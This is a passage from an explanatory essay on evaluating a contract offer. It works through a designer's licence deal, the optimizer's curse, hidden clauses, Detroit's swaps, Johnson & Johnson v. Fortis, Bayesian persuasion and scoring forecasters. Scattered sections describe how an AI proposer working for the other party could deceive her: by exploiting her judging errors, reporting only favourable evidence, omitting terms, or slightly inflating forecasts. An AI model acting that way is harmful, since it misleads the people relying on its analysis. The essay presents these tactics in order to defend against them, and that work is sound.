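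For the same reason, a wide search is often good for Ana. Suppose the true values of 1,000 deals vary around 70 with a standard deviation of 15, and she still errs by 5. The best-looking deal will seem to be worth about 121 but will be worth about 116. She will be a little disappointed but much better off than with her fallback. The danger is greatest when the deals have similar true values to her but some are much easier to misjudge than others. A proposer working for Bruno might produce such a set, since it has no reason to give her more than it must.

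The proposer has to predict her errors to exploit them, but it doesn't have to predict them well. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with her actual errors, the deal it picks from the thousand will seem worth about 86 on average, and she will accept more than nine times in ten. A correlation of about 0.12 is enough to raise the average to 80.

Even without any intent to harm Ana, a system that learns which drafts she tends to approve also learns her mistakes, unless its design separates them from her actual preferences. If she has twice approved a longer exclusive licence without thinking about the licence's final seven years, a system searching for drafts she will accept will drift towards longer exclusive licences. She can also select for her own mistakes by asking for 1,000 drafts, scoring them all and signing the one with the highest score.

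### Judging again from scratch

One remedy is to mark down high scores. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what one would have expected before making it. If drafts of this kind are typically worth m to Ana, with a true spread of s around that figure, and her judgments err by σ, her best estimate for a draft that she scored at v is

m + (v − m) × s² / (s² + σ²)

With m at 70 and both s and σ at 5, she should move every score halfway back to 70, so 94 becomes 82. If all the deals are truly worth the same, s is zero and she should ignore her score. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities should come from, which is a fair question here because a designer who has licensed only three or four designs has little experience from which to estimate them.

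Scoring the draft afresh requires less knowledge. Suppose Ana puts aside the draft that scored 94 and later prices every term again, making new errors unrelated to the old ones. The search selected the draft for her first set of errors, so her second score will average 78. She has to discard the first score, because averaging it with a 78 gives 86, which is high enough for the bad deal to pass.

One new score can still mislead her, because she will again overrate the deal by more than 2 about 34% of the time. Averaging four independent new scores lowers that to 21%. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the same pattern in AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best on a small test. When the system reused the same 16 test questions, the final score overstated the true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points.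 Rescoring the first and last versions on 64 new questions removed the bias on average, but individual estimates of the improvement were still off by about 6 points.

Ana's second judgment will probably not be fully independent of her first. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) distinguishes between noise, which changes from one judgment to the next, and bias, which a judge carries into all of them. Repetition averages out only the noise. If half of the variance in Ana's errors comes from lasting habits, such as undervaluing her own time, the draft that first scored 94 will score 86 on average when she scores it again, and it will usually pass a second time.

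Waiting helps somewhat. *Measuring the crowd within again* recounts an experiment by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler in which people answered general knowledge questions twice. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than one guess, and the benefit was larger when the guesses were three weeks apart. Another person's guess usually helps more than one's own second guess, as *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* also found. A fellow designer can tell Ana how many days "ten days of technical help" usually turns into, though a friend can't know what the credit on the packaging means to her. She should pick people who think differently from one another. In Arbuzov's model, twelve judges whose lasting biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges.

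Repeating a calculation doesn't help if the method is wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts well on ordinary data and passes a test on data it has not seen, yet the option it ranks highest is worth nothing. The search had pushed the choice to an extreme where the model was no longer accurate. Ana's method of adding up the terms also fails for the ten-year licence. However carefully she prices every term again next month, the total will still be 105, because the missing 27 doesn't belong to any single term. She would find it by imagining that another manufacturer asks for the design in year six of the licence.

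## Finding the conditions that change what a deal pays

When Ana priced the terms of the licence, she assumed that only the regulator's decision could change her payments. Rereading the text, she finds a clause that lets Bruno take back 40 if the first batch is recalled. It was easy to miss because it only reduces a payment she had already counted, without giving her anything or requiring her to act.

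### Questions to ask about each payment and duty

A party can look for such clauses by taking each payment and duty in turn, on both sides of the deal, and asking what would start, stop, reduce or reverse it. For each event on the list, the party then asks who controls it and what happens if the contract doesn't cover it. Part of Ana's list looks like this:

| Payment or duty | What changes it | Who controls that | What the licence leaves open |
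|---|---|---|---|
| First payment of 60 | A recall reverses up to 40 of it | Bruno or the regulator | Whether a fault in Bruno's factory counts |
| Second payment of 60 | Approval starts it, and a recall reduces it by 40 | The regulator, but only if Bruno applies | What Bruno owes if he never applies |
| Ten days of technical help | Bruno's request starts it | Bruno | Whether fixing a recalled product uses up the ten days |
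| Three years of exclusivity | The end of the third year stops it | Nobody | Whether it ends early if Bruno stops production |

Starting from the payments works better than reading the contract from start to finish, because a condition may be far from the payment it affects, in a definition or in a separate document that the contract incorporates. Searching for words like "if", "unless" and "subject to" finds many conditions, but a narrow definition of "net sales" can reduce a royalty without using any of them.

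The gaps in the last column can be expensive. For example, if approval comes by a route the drafters didn't expect, the parties may end up in court over whether the payment is due, as Johnson & Johnson did with the former owners of a company it had bought.

### What the recall clause costs Ana

Ana puts the chance of a recall at 30%, whatever the regulator decides. Bruno can sell the product abroad without approval, so there will be a first batch either way. The deal now has four possible outcomes instead of two.

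| Approval | Recall | Chance | Ana receives | Chance × amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | 120 | 58.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% | 80 | 16.8 |
| No | No | 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% | 60 | 12.6 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | 20 | 1.8 |
| | | 100% | | 90.0 |

The clause lowers the deal's value from 102 to 90, and Ana's margin over her fallback from 22 to 10. The licence still passes, but a draft she had valued at 91 before finding the clause would fail.

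Ana could have reached 90 faster by subtracting 30% of 40 from 102. That shortcut works even if approval and recalls are connected, as long as the overall chance of a recall is still 30%. But a connection would change how often the worst outcome happens. If one design flaw caused both problems, so that recalls happened only when approval failed, Ana would have a 70% chance of 120 and a 30% chance of 20. The average would still be 90, but she would be more than three times as likely to end up with 20 as she would be if the two problems were unconnected.

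In that outcome, Ana has to return money she has already received. If Bruno could deduct the 40 only from the second payment, she would keep 60 whenever approval failed, and the deal would be worth 93.6.

The 30% figure also depends on recalls being outside Bruno's control. If recalling the first batch cost him 25 and he got 40 back from Ana, he would gain 15 by recalling it even over a scratch in the paint. If he did so every time, the licence would be worth only 62 to Ana. She should ask for the clause to cover only recalls that a regulator orders because of a fault in her design.

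### When looking for problems isn't worth the cost

People often sign standard contracts without searching them like this, and sometimes they are right not to. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) models a buyer and a seller who know a standard contract may not suit them but don't know what is wrong with it. Before signing, either can spend time or money to find out.

Suppose a clinic is buying a booking system that costs the supplier 40 to provide (again in thousands of dollars). The standard version is worth 100 to the clinic if it suits, but there is a 30% chance that it doesn't, and then it is worth only 70 until the supplier changes it. Suppose also that the change costs the supplier nothing and that the two sides always split gains equally. A system that certainly suited the clinic would sell for 70. If the clinic discovers the problem after signing, it has to pay another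 15 for the change. Both sides know this may happen, so the standard version sells for 4.5 less, at 65.5.

If the clinic secretly investigates first and finds the problem, it can order the right version for 70 instead of paying 65.5 and then 15. That saves 10.5, so a thorough investigation is worth up to 30% of 10.5, or 3.15, to the clinic. But the supplier loses whatever the clinic saves, because the change costs the same before or after signing. A supplier that expects the clinic to investigate will also offer a smaller discount. In Tirole's model, the buyer bears the whole cost of its investigation, and the two sides together may spend too much on perfecting the contract. Investigation creates value for the two sides together only if changes cost more after signing than before.

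If the supplier knows about the problem and the clinic doesn't, the supplier has little reason to mention it, because it earns 30 by speaking up and 40.5 by keeping quiet. It would speak up only if a late change cost more than 21, because it would then gain too little from selling the change later.

Competition among suppliers lowers the price, but the clinic has just as much reason to investigate, because after signing it must still buy any change from the supplier it chose. Tirole finds that repeat business helps more, because a supplier that wants the next contract may make the change at cost. A shorter contract can also help, because the parties can settle the details of the next one once they know what they need.

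### Events the reader has not thought of

The clinic at least suspects that something may be wrong, but the buyer in Filiz-Ozbay's (2011) *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* does not. For example, a homeowner may have thought about fire but never about floods, while her insurer knows about both. She will consider floods if the policy mentions them, but if it mentions only fire, she will go on believing that fire is the only risk.

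Filiz-Ozbay proves that with a single insurer, there is always an equilibrium (a set of offers and beliefs in which neither side gains by acting differently) where the insurer mentions no risks the homeowner hasn't already thought of. The insurer could sell more cover by bringing up floods, but the homeowner would then have to guess how likely floods are, and her guess might be too low for the insurer to profit from the extra cover.

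She might also guess far too high. In one of Filiz-Ozbay's examples, a loss of 100 has a 99% chance and a loss of 900 has a 1% chance, and the buyer knows only about the smaller one. When the insurer mentions the larger loss, she concludes that it is 99% likely and pays a premium of about 896 for cover that costs the insurer 108 on average. She could have caught the mistake by asking why the insurer told her. If the large loss were that likely, the insurer would make only about 4, whereas it could have made 99 by covering just the small loss and not mentioning the large one. Ana can ask the same question if the proposer warns her about an unfamiliar danger and offers her protection for a price.

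A clause excluding "anything not specified here" doesn't alert the homeowner, because she thinks the policy has already covered every risk. Real people are often more suspicious, but they still can't tell from a general exclusion what to worry about.

Competition works better here than in Tirole's model. If every insurer sells fire cover at cost, one of them can win the homeowner's business by telling her about floods and covering them too. Filiz-Ozbay shows that full disclosure is then a possible equilibrium, but not the only one. If an overlooked loss is at least as bad for the homeowner as the risks she already knows about, some disclosure is certain, at least when all the insurers behave alike. They may still leave out smaller losses.

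All the insurers in this model know every risk, but Bruno's competitors may not. Ana can still check a few other manufacturers' standard licences for events that hers doesn't mention.

### Why rivals may not expose a hidden price

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) describes a market in which rivals could expose a hidden charge for free but choose not to. In its main example, a hotel room costs 100 dollars to supply. Guests don't think about parking or phone calls when they book, but end up spending 20 dollars on these extras, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition therefore drives the room's advertised price down to 80 dollars.

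Suppose a rival charges 100 with free extras and tells everyone about the first hotel's charges. The guests now know to bring a mobile phone and take a taxi. If avoiding the extras is 10 dollars' worth of trouble, the first hotel's total comes to 90, which is still less than the rival's 100, so they stay there. The rival has paid for a campaign that helps its competitor's customers but doesn't win them over. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

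The result depends on how many guests overlook the extras. If 60% do and the rest avoid them, the room is priced at 88. Avoiding the extras costs 10, so an informed guest's total is 98, and they still prefer this room to the rival's. If only 40% overlook the extras, the room is priced at 92, the informed guest's total is 102, and honest advertising is profitable. In general, hotels hide the charge if the share of unaware guests is greater than the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price, which is 10/20 here.

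Ana can't avoid a recall the way a hotel guest can avoid using the phone. A manufacturer that offered the same licence without the recall clause could therefore win her over by pointing out the clause in the proposed deal. Competition works better against hidden conditions that an informed party can't easily avoid.

Disclosure rules have had mixed results. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. A label showing the price per page might help buyers, but no single figure can summarize the thousands of services and fees that come with a bank account. Customers also learn about a charge by paying it, though firms can then invent new charges.

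### Detroit's interest-rate swaps

The condition that harmed Detroit was in the contract from the start. The main facts come from the City of Detroit's *Statement of Stipulated Facts Regarding Motion of Debtor* (2013), which the city and many of its creditors and insurers agreed to during its bankruptcy.

In 2006, Detroit raised money for its pension funds partly through $800 million of certificates with a floating interest rate. To protect the city from rising rates, two corporations the city had created signed swaps with UBS and with SBS, a firm backed by Merrill Lynch. The corporations would use city money to pay a fixed rate of about 6.25% and would receive the floating rate. On these terms alone, Detroit's cost was predictable.

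But the banks could end the swaps early and collect their market value if the certificates lost their investment-grade rating and the companies insuring them were also downgraded. Both had happened by January 2009. Interest rates were very low by then, so ending the swaps would have cost the city 300 to 400 million dollars at once. The city already faced a projected budget gap of 300 million dollars, and its financial adviser told The Bond Buyer that the city didn't have the money (*Cash-Poor Detroit Resolves Swaps Mess*, 2009).

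A condition that needs two downgrades can be more likely than it looks, because a financial crisis can weaken a city and its insurers together. If each downgrade had a 5% chance and they were independent, both would happen one time in 400, but a shared cause raises those odds. A crisis also tends to bring down interest rates, and lower rates made the city's bill larger. Paying it could also have made the city's credit worse. According to The Bond Buyer's *Junk-Level Detroit Engages Law Firms as Swap Payments Loom*, the rating agency Moody's warned of further action if the city had to pay.

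In June 2009, the banks agreed to amend the swaps instead of collecting. The fixed rate rose by 0.1 percentage points, or about 800,000 dollars a year, which was the smallest part of what the city gave up. The amended contracts added eleven events that would let the banks terminate. The city also pledged its casino taxes, about 15 million dollars a month, which now went into a special account. The account released the money to the city once the city had set aside roughly 4 million for the swaps. After a termination event, the account would stop paying the city, so the city risked losing access to 15 million a month over a monthly obligation of 4 million.

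The banks also gained the right to end the swaps at any time if they waived what the city's side owed. Justia's *In re* (2014), a summary of a later appeal, describes this as effectively ending the city's protection, presumably because the banks could leave if rates rose and the swaps started to cost them money. Detroit may still have been right to sign, since its fallback was a bill it couldn't pay. But anyone who judged the new deal by the change in the interest rate would have missed most of its cost.

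Five termination events followed between March 2012 and July 2013: another downgrade, the governor's declaration of a financial emergency, the appointment of an emergency manager, a missed payment and the bankruptcy filing. The banks didn't cut off the casino money, but Syncora, one of the insurers, gave notice of a default, and the city needed a restraining order to get the money released.

Detroit calculated that ending its swaps would have cost $296.5 million in June 2013. According to BenefitsPRO's *Detroit allowed to pay UBS, BofA $85 million to end* (2014), the city first agreed to pay $230 million, then $165 million. Judge Steven Rhodes rejected the second figure in January 2014 and approved a settlement of about $85 million that April. Bond Case Briefs' *Judge Approves Pact to End Detroit Swap Deal* (2014) reports that Rhodes thought the city had a reasonable chance of avoiding the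 payment entirely if it sued. The city's fallback of suing was therefore better than its first two settlements implied.

The swaps had also cost taxpayers about 200 million dollars since 2009, but that figure overstates the harm, because low rates reduced the interest on the certificates. The stipulated facts don't show whether officials overlooked the downgrade condition in 2006 or knowingly accepted it. *Pensioners Win and Banks Lose Round Detroit Bankruptcy*, published by Demos, a campaign group that opposed the settlement, argues that simpler and less risky financing was available. The city did issue about 149 million dollars of fixed-rate certificates in 2006, which needed no swap.

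### What a list misses

A careful reader could have found all of Detroit's conditions in the documents. Ana's list will likewise contain the conditions the licence mentions, plus any others she thinks of. It won't include a shipping crisis that delays the first batch past the trade fair unless she thinks of that herself.

Defining events more precisely helps only up to a point. *Unforeseen contingencies*, by Nabil Al-Najjar, Luca Anderlini and Leonardo Felli, models events whose consequences and probabilities everyone understands, but which no finite description fully captures. Ana knows roughly what a recall is, but she may not know whether it counts as one if Bruno asks shops to send back one colour, or quietly replaces thirty units for customers who complain. She can settle both cases in the text and still meet a third. Even a complete list may not be enough, because some contracts have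 so many interacting conditions that they are hard to value however carefully a party reads them.

Ana can make the list longer by asking other designers how their licences went wrong, and she should do this before she asks the proposer for its own list. In *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao, 2021), a financial expert reveals every possibility to an investor who already knows about many of them, but only some or none to an investor who knows about few.

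She can also allow for conditions she may have missed. If her past licences paid about 5% less than she expected after reading them, she might value this one at 85.5 instead of 90.

### Terms that limit the damage

A cap on losses protects Ana even against events nobody listed. Suppose the licence caps total deductions and refunds, for any reason, at 20. The four outcomes become 120, 100, 60 and 40, and the deal is worth 96 to her. Bruno may ask for 6 off the first payment in return, which would bring the value back to 90, but she would still have a better worst case and protection against deductions she hadn't found. Detroit's insurers had such caps. If the banks ended the swaps, Syncora owed at most 27 million dollars and the other insurer at most 50 million, while the city's side owed the full market value.

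A cap on deductions doesn't help Ana if a payment never falls due, so she also needs a right to leave. The licence could return the design to her if the regulator refuses approval or if Bruno hasn't applied within a year. If she could then sell the design for 30, getting it back after a refusal would add 0.3 × 30 = 9 to the deal's value. She shouldn't assume that her present buyer will still be interested. She should also check Bruno's exit rights, since a right like the one Detroit gave its banks would let him keep the licence only as long as it suited him.

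Finally, Ana can require the proposer to list every term that could stop, reduce or reverse a payment to her, with the largest amount at stake for each. The list should start with the largest amounts, because the recall clause might otherwise be hard to find among two hundred trivial ones. She also needs Bruno to agree that any term missing from the list has no effect against her. Otherwise, a proposer working for him could still gain by leaving a term out, as Filiz-Ozbay's insurer does. Under this rule, even an accidental omission costs Bruno money, so he also has a reason to check the list.

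## Checking forecasts supplied by the proposer

Ana knows better than anyone what the licence's payments are worth to her, but she has no special knowledge of how the regulator will decide, and she took the 70% forecast from the proposer. Each ten percentage points added to that forecast raises the deal's apparent value by 6. A proposer working for Bruno can therefore make the licence look worth 6 more to Ana either by offering her 6 more up front, at Bruno's expense, or by raising the forecast to 80%, at no cost to him.

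A contingent payment weakens the check because the party may have to rely on a probability estimate from someone who wants the deal accepted. Ana should first find out whether her answer depends on the forecast. If it does, she can work out how wrong the forecast would have to be to change her answer before deciding whether to pay for another one.

### Comparing outcome by outcome

If a deal beats the fallback in every possible outcome, a party can accept it without any forecast. Suppose a different draft, with no recall clause, paid Ana 85 now and 20 more on approval. She would get at least 85 whatever the regulator did, and her fallback is worth 80. (If she didn't trust her estimate of the outside sale either, she would need a worst outcome above 100, which is the most that sale could bring.)

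The proposed licence fails this test. With the recall clause it pays 120, 80, 60 or 20, and only 120 is more than 80.

Ana also has to ask whether the event would change her fallback. Suppose the outside buyer would pay 40 extra if the same regulator approved the product. Her fallback would then be worth 0.8 × 140 = 112 with approval and 80 without it. The draft that pays 85 plus 20 on approval would be worth 7 less than her fallback with approval and 5 more without it, so a forecast that approval is likely would be a reason to refuse the draft.

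### The break-even probability

The break-even probability is the chance of an event at which the deal and the fallback are worth the same to the party. If the deal is worth H when the event happens and L when it doesn't, and the fallback is worth f either way, the break-even probability is

p* = (f − L) / (H − L)

Before Ana noticed the recall clause, H was 120 and L was 60, so p* was 20/60, or one third. The clause lowers both H and L by an average of 12, which raises p* to 32/60, or about 53%. The forecast of 70% can now be only 17 points too high without changing her answer, down from 37.

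Ana can use this test without her own probability estimate, because she only has to judge whether the chance of approval is above 53%. A little knowledge may be enough if the regulator approves nearly everything of this kind. But the threshold changes with her fallback.

| Ana's fallback value | Break-even probability without the recall clause | Break-even probability with it |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 17% | 37% |
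| 80 | 33% | 53% |
| 90 | 50% | 70% |
| 95 | 58% | 78% |

If she thought her outside sale was 90% likely to close, the licence as valued using the proposer's forecast would be worth only just as much as her fallback.

The forecast also has to be about the event that triggers the payment. A 70% forecast of "approval" might mean the chance of approval by any route if Bruno applies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he never applies, and a 10% chance that an approval comes by a route the contract doesn't count. The chance of payment is then 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 57%, which is barely above break-even.

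### Getting a second forecast

When the answer is that close, an independent forecast may be worth paying for. Suppose Ana thinks the chance of payment is equally likely to be 70% or 40%. The licence is then worth 81 to her on average, just above her fallback of 80, so she would sign. If an expert told her which figure was right, she could sign in the first case, where the deal is worth 90, and keep her fallback in the second, for an average of 85. The expert's answer is therefore worth up to 4 to her.

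A good forecaster usually starts from how often similar things have happened. The largest record of payments like Ana's second one comes from earn-outs in company sales, where the buyer pays part of the price later if the business meets certain targets. SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) draws on deals in which the firm represented the sellers. Outside the life sciences, buyers had paid something in 59% of deals with an earn-out, but only 21% of the maximum amount. In the life sciences, sellers had achieved 22% of the milestones that had come due and collected 19% of the money.

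Fierce Biotech's *Average biopharma biobucks decline, while upfront deal payments rise* gives the counts behind the life-science figures. Of 609 milestones due by mid-2025 in 128 deals, sellers had reached 136, worth $6.5 billion, and missed 443, worth $27.4 billion, while 30 were pending. In 45% of the deals, sellers had received no earn-out money. BioSpace's *Just 9.5% of Life Sciences M&A Milestones Have Been Paid Since 2008* reports a lower share, presumably because it counts milestones that are not yet due. Earn-outs are still popular. S&P Global (2025) counted $51 billion of private equity and venture capital exits with earn-outs in the year to October 2025, the highest total since at least 2018.

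These figures don't show that the sellers misjudged their deals. They may have expected little from the later payments and bargained accordingly, and the maximum often includes payments for sales targets that nobody thought likely. Some of the earn-outs outside the life sciences may still pay out. But a seller who counts a contingent payment at close to its full amount is probably making a mistake. If Ana's second payment were as unlikely as the average life-science milestone, the licence would be worth about 61 to her. The regulator's record with products like Bruno's is a much better guide for her than the 22% figure, because her product isn't a drug.

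### Misleading someone with true evidence

A proposer can push a party over its break-even probability without saying anything false. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who always wants a conviction. Both he and the judge know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which tests to order and whom to question, but he must report the full result honestly. Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of the time.

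The prosecutor does better with a less precise investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result therefore means that guilt is exactly 50% likely, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Similarly, Kamenica (2019) notes in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* that a school may get its students better jobs by issuing only coarse grades, even if employers know exactly what it is doing.

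Suppose Ana puts the chance of approval at 40% before seeing any evidence, which is too low for her to sign. A proposer working for Bruno chooses a laboratory test for the product. Out of 100 such products, the 40 that will win approval all pass the test, but so do 35 of the 60 that won't. The product therefore has a 75% chance of passing, and a pass raises its chance of approval to 53%, which is just high enough for Ana to sign.

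If she interprets the pass correctly, she is no better or worse off than if she had refused, because the licence is worth 80 to her whenever she signs. A test that revealed the regulator's decision in advance would have let her sign only when approval was coming, raising her average result to about 91. If the proposer expects her to read too much into a pass, it can choose an even easier test and get her to sign deals worth less than her fallback.

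Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't hide a result once he has it, but many proposers can. An AI system can compare Bruno's product with hundreds of groups of past applications and report only the most favorable comparison. For example, the regulator may have approved 70% of products in the category but only 45% of those from first-time applicants like Bruno.

Ana can keep the proposer from choosing the evidence by requesting specific records, such as every application for a similar product in the last five years, before anyone knows what they will show. She should also ask directly what evidence counts against the forecast, because a false answer is easier to prove in court than an omission nobody asked about.

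### Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis

In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a forecast that omitted bad news and a payment that depended on the wrong kind of approval. In 2019, Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, which made surgical robots, for $3.4 billion up front. It promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten milestones, eight of which required clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). J&J paid none of the additional money, and Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of Auris's former shareholders.

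One milestone payment, of $100 million, depended on the FDA clearing an Auris robot to treat lung tissue using a J&J catheter. On a call in January 2019, J&J's chief executive, Alex Gorsky, told the head of Auris that this was so certain that J&J regarded the payment as "effective up front". The court summarized J&J as having portrayed the milestone as "essentially certain". But a patient in a study of the catheter had died seven weeks before the call, and the FDA had opened an inspection into whether the study broke its rules. J&J's deal team had known for ten days, but Auris found out only after the sale had closed.

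J&J argued that Gorsky was sincerely confident, and pointed to internal estimates that the chance of success was still 85%. The court upheld the finding of fraud anyway, because under Delaware law reckless indifference to the truth is enough. Even at 85%, the expected value of the 100 million dollar payment was only 85 million. J&J also argued that it had reported the death to the FDA, which published the report in a public database. The courts replied that Auris had no reason to look there, and J&J couldn't show that the report was public before the sale closed. The shareholders kept an award of 60.9 million dollars, the trial judge's estimate of what Auris could reasonably have expected the milestone to be worth.

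The shareholders lost a larger claim over a second robot, iPlatform. A payment of 400 million dollars depended on "510(k)" clearance, which is for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Four months after the sale closed, the FDA said that first-generation surgical robots could no longer use that route, though they could still apply through De Novo, a route for new kinds of device. The trial judge held that J&J should have pursued De Novo approval and treated it as equivalent to 510(k) clearance. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the contract mentioned only 510(k) and the parties could have foreseen the problem. The FDA had warned Auris months before the signing that 510(k) might not be available. The Supreme Court's decision cost the shareholders 300 million dollars, which is the 400 million multiplied by the 75% chance of success the parties had estimated at the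 time of the merger.

J&J did have to pay for five other iPlatform milestones, worth 150 million dollars each. A robot with De Novo approval for a first use could have sought 510(k) clearance for more uses, and J&J had promised to work as hard on iPlatform as on its own priority devices. But it made iPlatform compete with an in-house robot and then merged the two projects. When Gorsky asked why the merged project looked less valuable, the chief financial officer answered that it looked better once you considered what would happen to the contingent payment. The parties had estimated an 80% chance of reaching these milestones, so the award was 600 million dollars. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis, puts the final judgment at about 811 million, presumably including interest.

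The shareholders waited more than five years for that judgment, and the lawyers spent 78 days taking depositions. Ana can't fight a case like that over a $60,000 payment, so she needs the contract to protect her. *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and colleagues) suggests defining a milestone to include alternative or successor routes to approval. *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues) adds that a seller should consider writing the buyer's statements about the chance of success into the contract.

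A promise that approval is 70% likely would be hard to enforce, since a refusal doesn't prove it false. Ana would do better to have Bruno promise that he has shown her every test result, complaint and letter from the regulator. She should also check whether the contract says that she hasn't relied on anything outside it. If the 70% appears only in the proposer's covering note, such a clause could leave her with no claim. Auris never agreed to one, which is why its shareholders could sue over a remark on a phone call.

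### Scoring a forecaster's record

A single forecast of 70% is compatible with either outcome, but a long record can show whether a forecaster exaggerates. Suppose the events a proposer calls 70% likely happen 53% of the time. In 20 forecasts, they will happen about 11 times instead of 14, which could easily be bad luck. In 100 forecasts, they will happen about 53 times instead of 70, a gap almost certainly too large to be bad luck. The record has to include every forecast the proposer made, including those for deals the parties refused, or the proposer could leave out its worst ones.

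A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a number. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability it really believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which uses the squared distance between forecast and outcome. Written so that higher is better, it is

S = 1 − (x − q)²

where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a score of

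p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The forecaster's choice of q affects only the last term, which is smallest when q equals p. A proposer that believes the probability is 50% therefore expects a score of 0.75 if it reports 50% and 0.71 if it reports 70%.

Some natural-looking scoring rules reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

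Even a strictly proper rule makes honest reporting the best choice only for a forecaster with nothing at stake besides its score. Suppose the proposer believes that approval is 50% likely and Ana's signature is worth 10 to Bruno. By saying 54%, the proposer gets her to sign and lowers its expected score by just 0.0016. A point would have to be worth more than 6,250, or over six million dollars, to make that lie unprofitable. Larger lies are much easier to deter. Reporting 54% when the true belief is 30% lowers the expected score by 0.058, so a point would need to be worth only about 174. The small lie also does Ana less harm, since it leaves her with a deal worth 78, compared with 66 after the larger lie.

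### How well AI systems forecast

AI researchers also use the Brier score. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), for example, applies it to language models and prediction markets. Researchers usually report the squared error alone, so lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the public test ForecastBench, reported an adjusted error of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model it had tested. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around late 2026. Today's models are several generations newer, so Ana can reasonably expect a good one to be about as accurate as a skilled human on public questions, or perhaps more accurate.

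AI models' forecasts are hard to test fairly. Daniel Paleka and colleagues warned in 2025 that when a model is tested on past events, the answers may already be in its training data or available through a search engine. Researchers can avoid this with live questions, as in *ForecastGym* (2026), or with simulated worlds, as in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026). Rankings can also mislead, because the forecasting site Metaculus rates models by comparing them head to head. A model can rank high there by beating its rivals even if events it gives a 70% chance don't happen 70% of the time.

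Skill at forecasting public questions may not carry over to Ana's licence. Public questions often come with news coverage and other people's forecasts. Bruno's application has neither, and the most useful evidence is probably in his files. Even a very good forecaster who hadn't heard about the patient's death would have been far too optimistic about J&J's catheter. The chance of approval also depends on how hard Bruno tries after Ana has signed, and a forecaster has little evidence of that besides his word.

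The tests also give models no reason to slant their answers, while a proposer may have one. Even an honest proposer can send Ana inflated forecasts if it searches thousands of drafts for one that both sides will like, because the optimizer's curse applies to errors in its forecasts as well as to errors in her scores.

Ana can at least look for contradictions. If the proposer says approval is 70% likely, and in a separate conversation puts the chance of no approval at 45%, the two answers can't both be right. Paleka and colleagues found that models which contradict themselves less tend to forecast better. But a proposer that always adds 20 points to the chance of approval, and subtracts 20 from the chance of no approval, will pass this test.

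### Asking for a guarantee or more money up front

Bruno gains if Ana believes the forecast, so she can ask him to share the risk that it is too high. If approval really is 70% likely, the second payment costs him 42 on average. He could instead pay her 51 if the regulator approves and 21 if it doesn't, which would also cost him 42 on average. Ana would then break even at a 37% chance of approval instead of 53%.

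If Bruno privately thinks that approval is only 40% likely, he expects the original second payment to cost him 24 and the guaranteed version to cost him 33. He will probably resist the change, and Ana can learn something about the forecast from his resistance that she couldn't have learned from the proposer's analysis. The guarantee also gives him less reason to sabotage or neglect the application. Under the proposed licence, an approval costs him 60 more than a refusal, but the guarantee reduces that difference to 30. Because Bruno may be short of money just when the regulator has turned his product down, Ana could ask him to place the guaranteed 21 with a third party when they sign.

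The simplest remedy is for Bruno to pay more at signing and less on approval. On the proposer's forecast, he should be willing to replace the second payment with 42 at signing. The licence would then be worth 90 to Ana whatever the regulator decided, after allowing for a recall. Even paying 20 more at signing and about 29 less on approval would lower her break-even probability to 38%.

Biopharma sellers seem to have moved in this direction. Fierce Biotech reports that the average upfront payment rose from 272 million dollars in the two years to mid-2021 to 386 million in the two years to mid-2025. The average potential earn-out fell from 683 million during the pandemic to 437 million. Sellers may have learned to distrust later payments, or buyers may have chosen companies whose products were closer to market.

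Bruno could have honest reasons to refuse all of this. He may not have the cash until the product sells, or he may not want to risk so much on a regulator's decision. He may also think approval is less likely than Ana does. Then leaving some of the money contingent on approval can suit them both.

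## Deals both sides accept because they predict different outcomes

If Ana believes the 70% forecast and Bruno privately puts the chance of approval at 40%, she expects the second payment to be worth 42 on average, while he expects it to cost him only 24. Both would therefore prefer a payment that depends on approval to a fixed payment of 33. But Bruno pays whatever Ana receives, so the advantage they both see comes entirely from their disagreement. Such disagreement can make a deal pass both parties' checks even when the deal creates no value.

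### A bet that passes both checks

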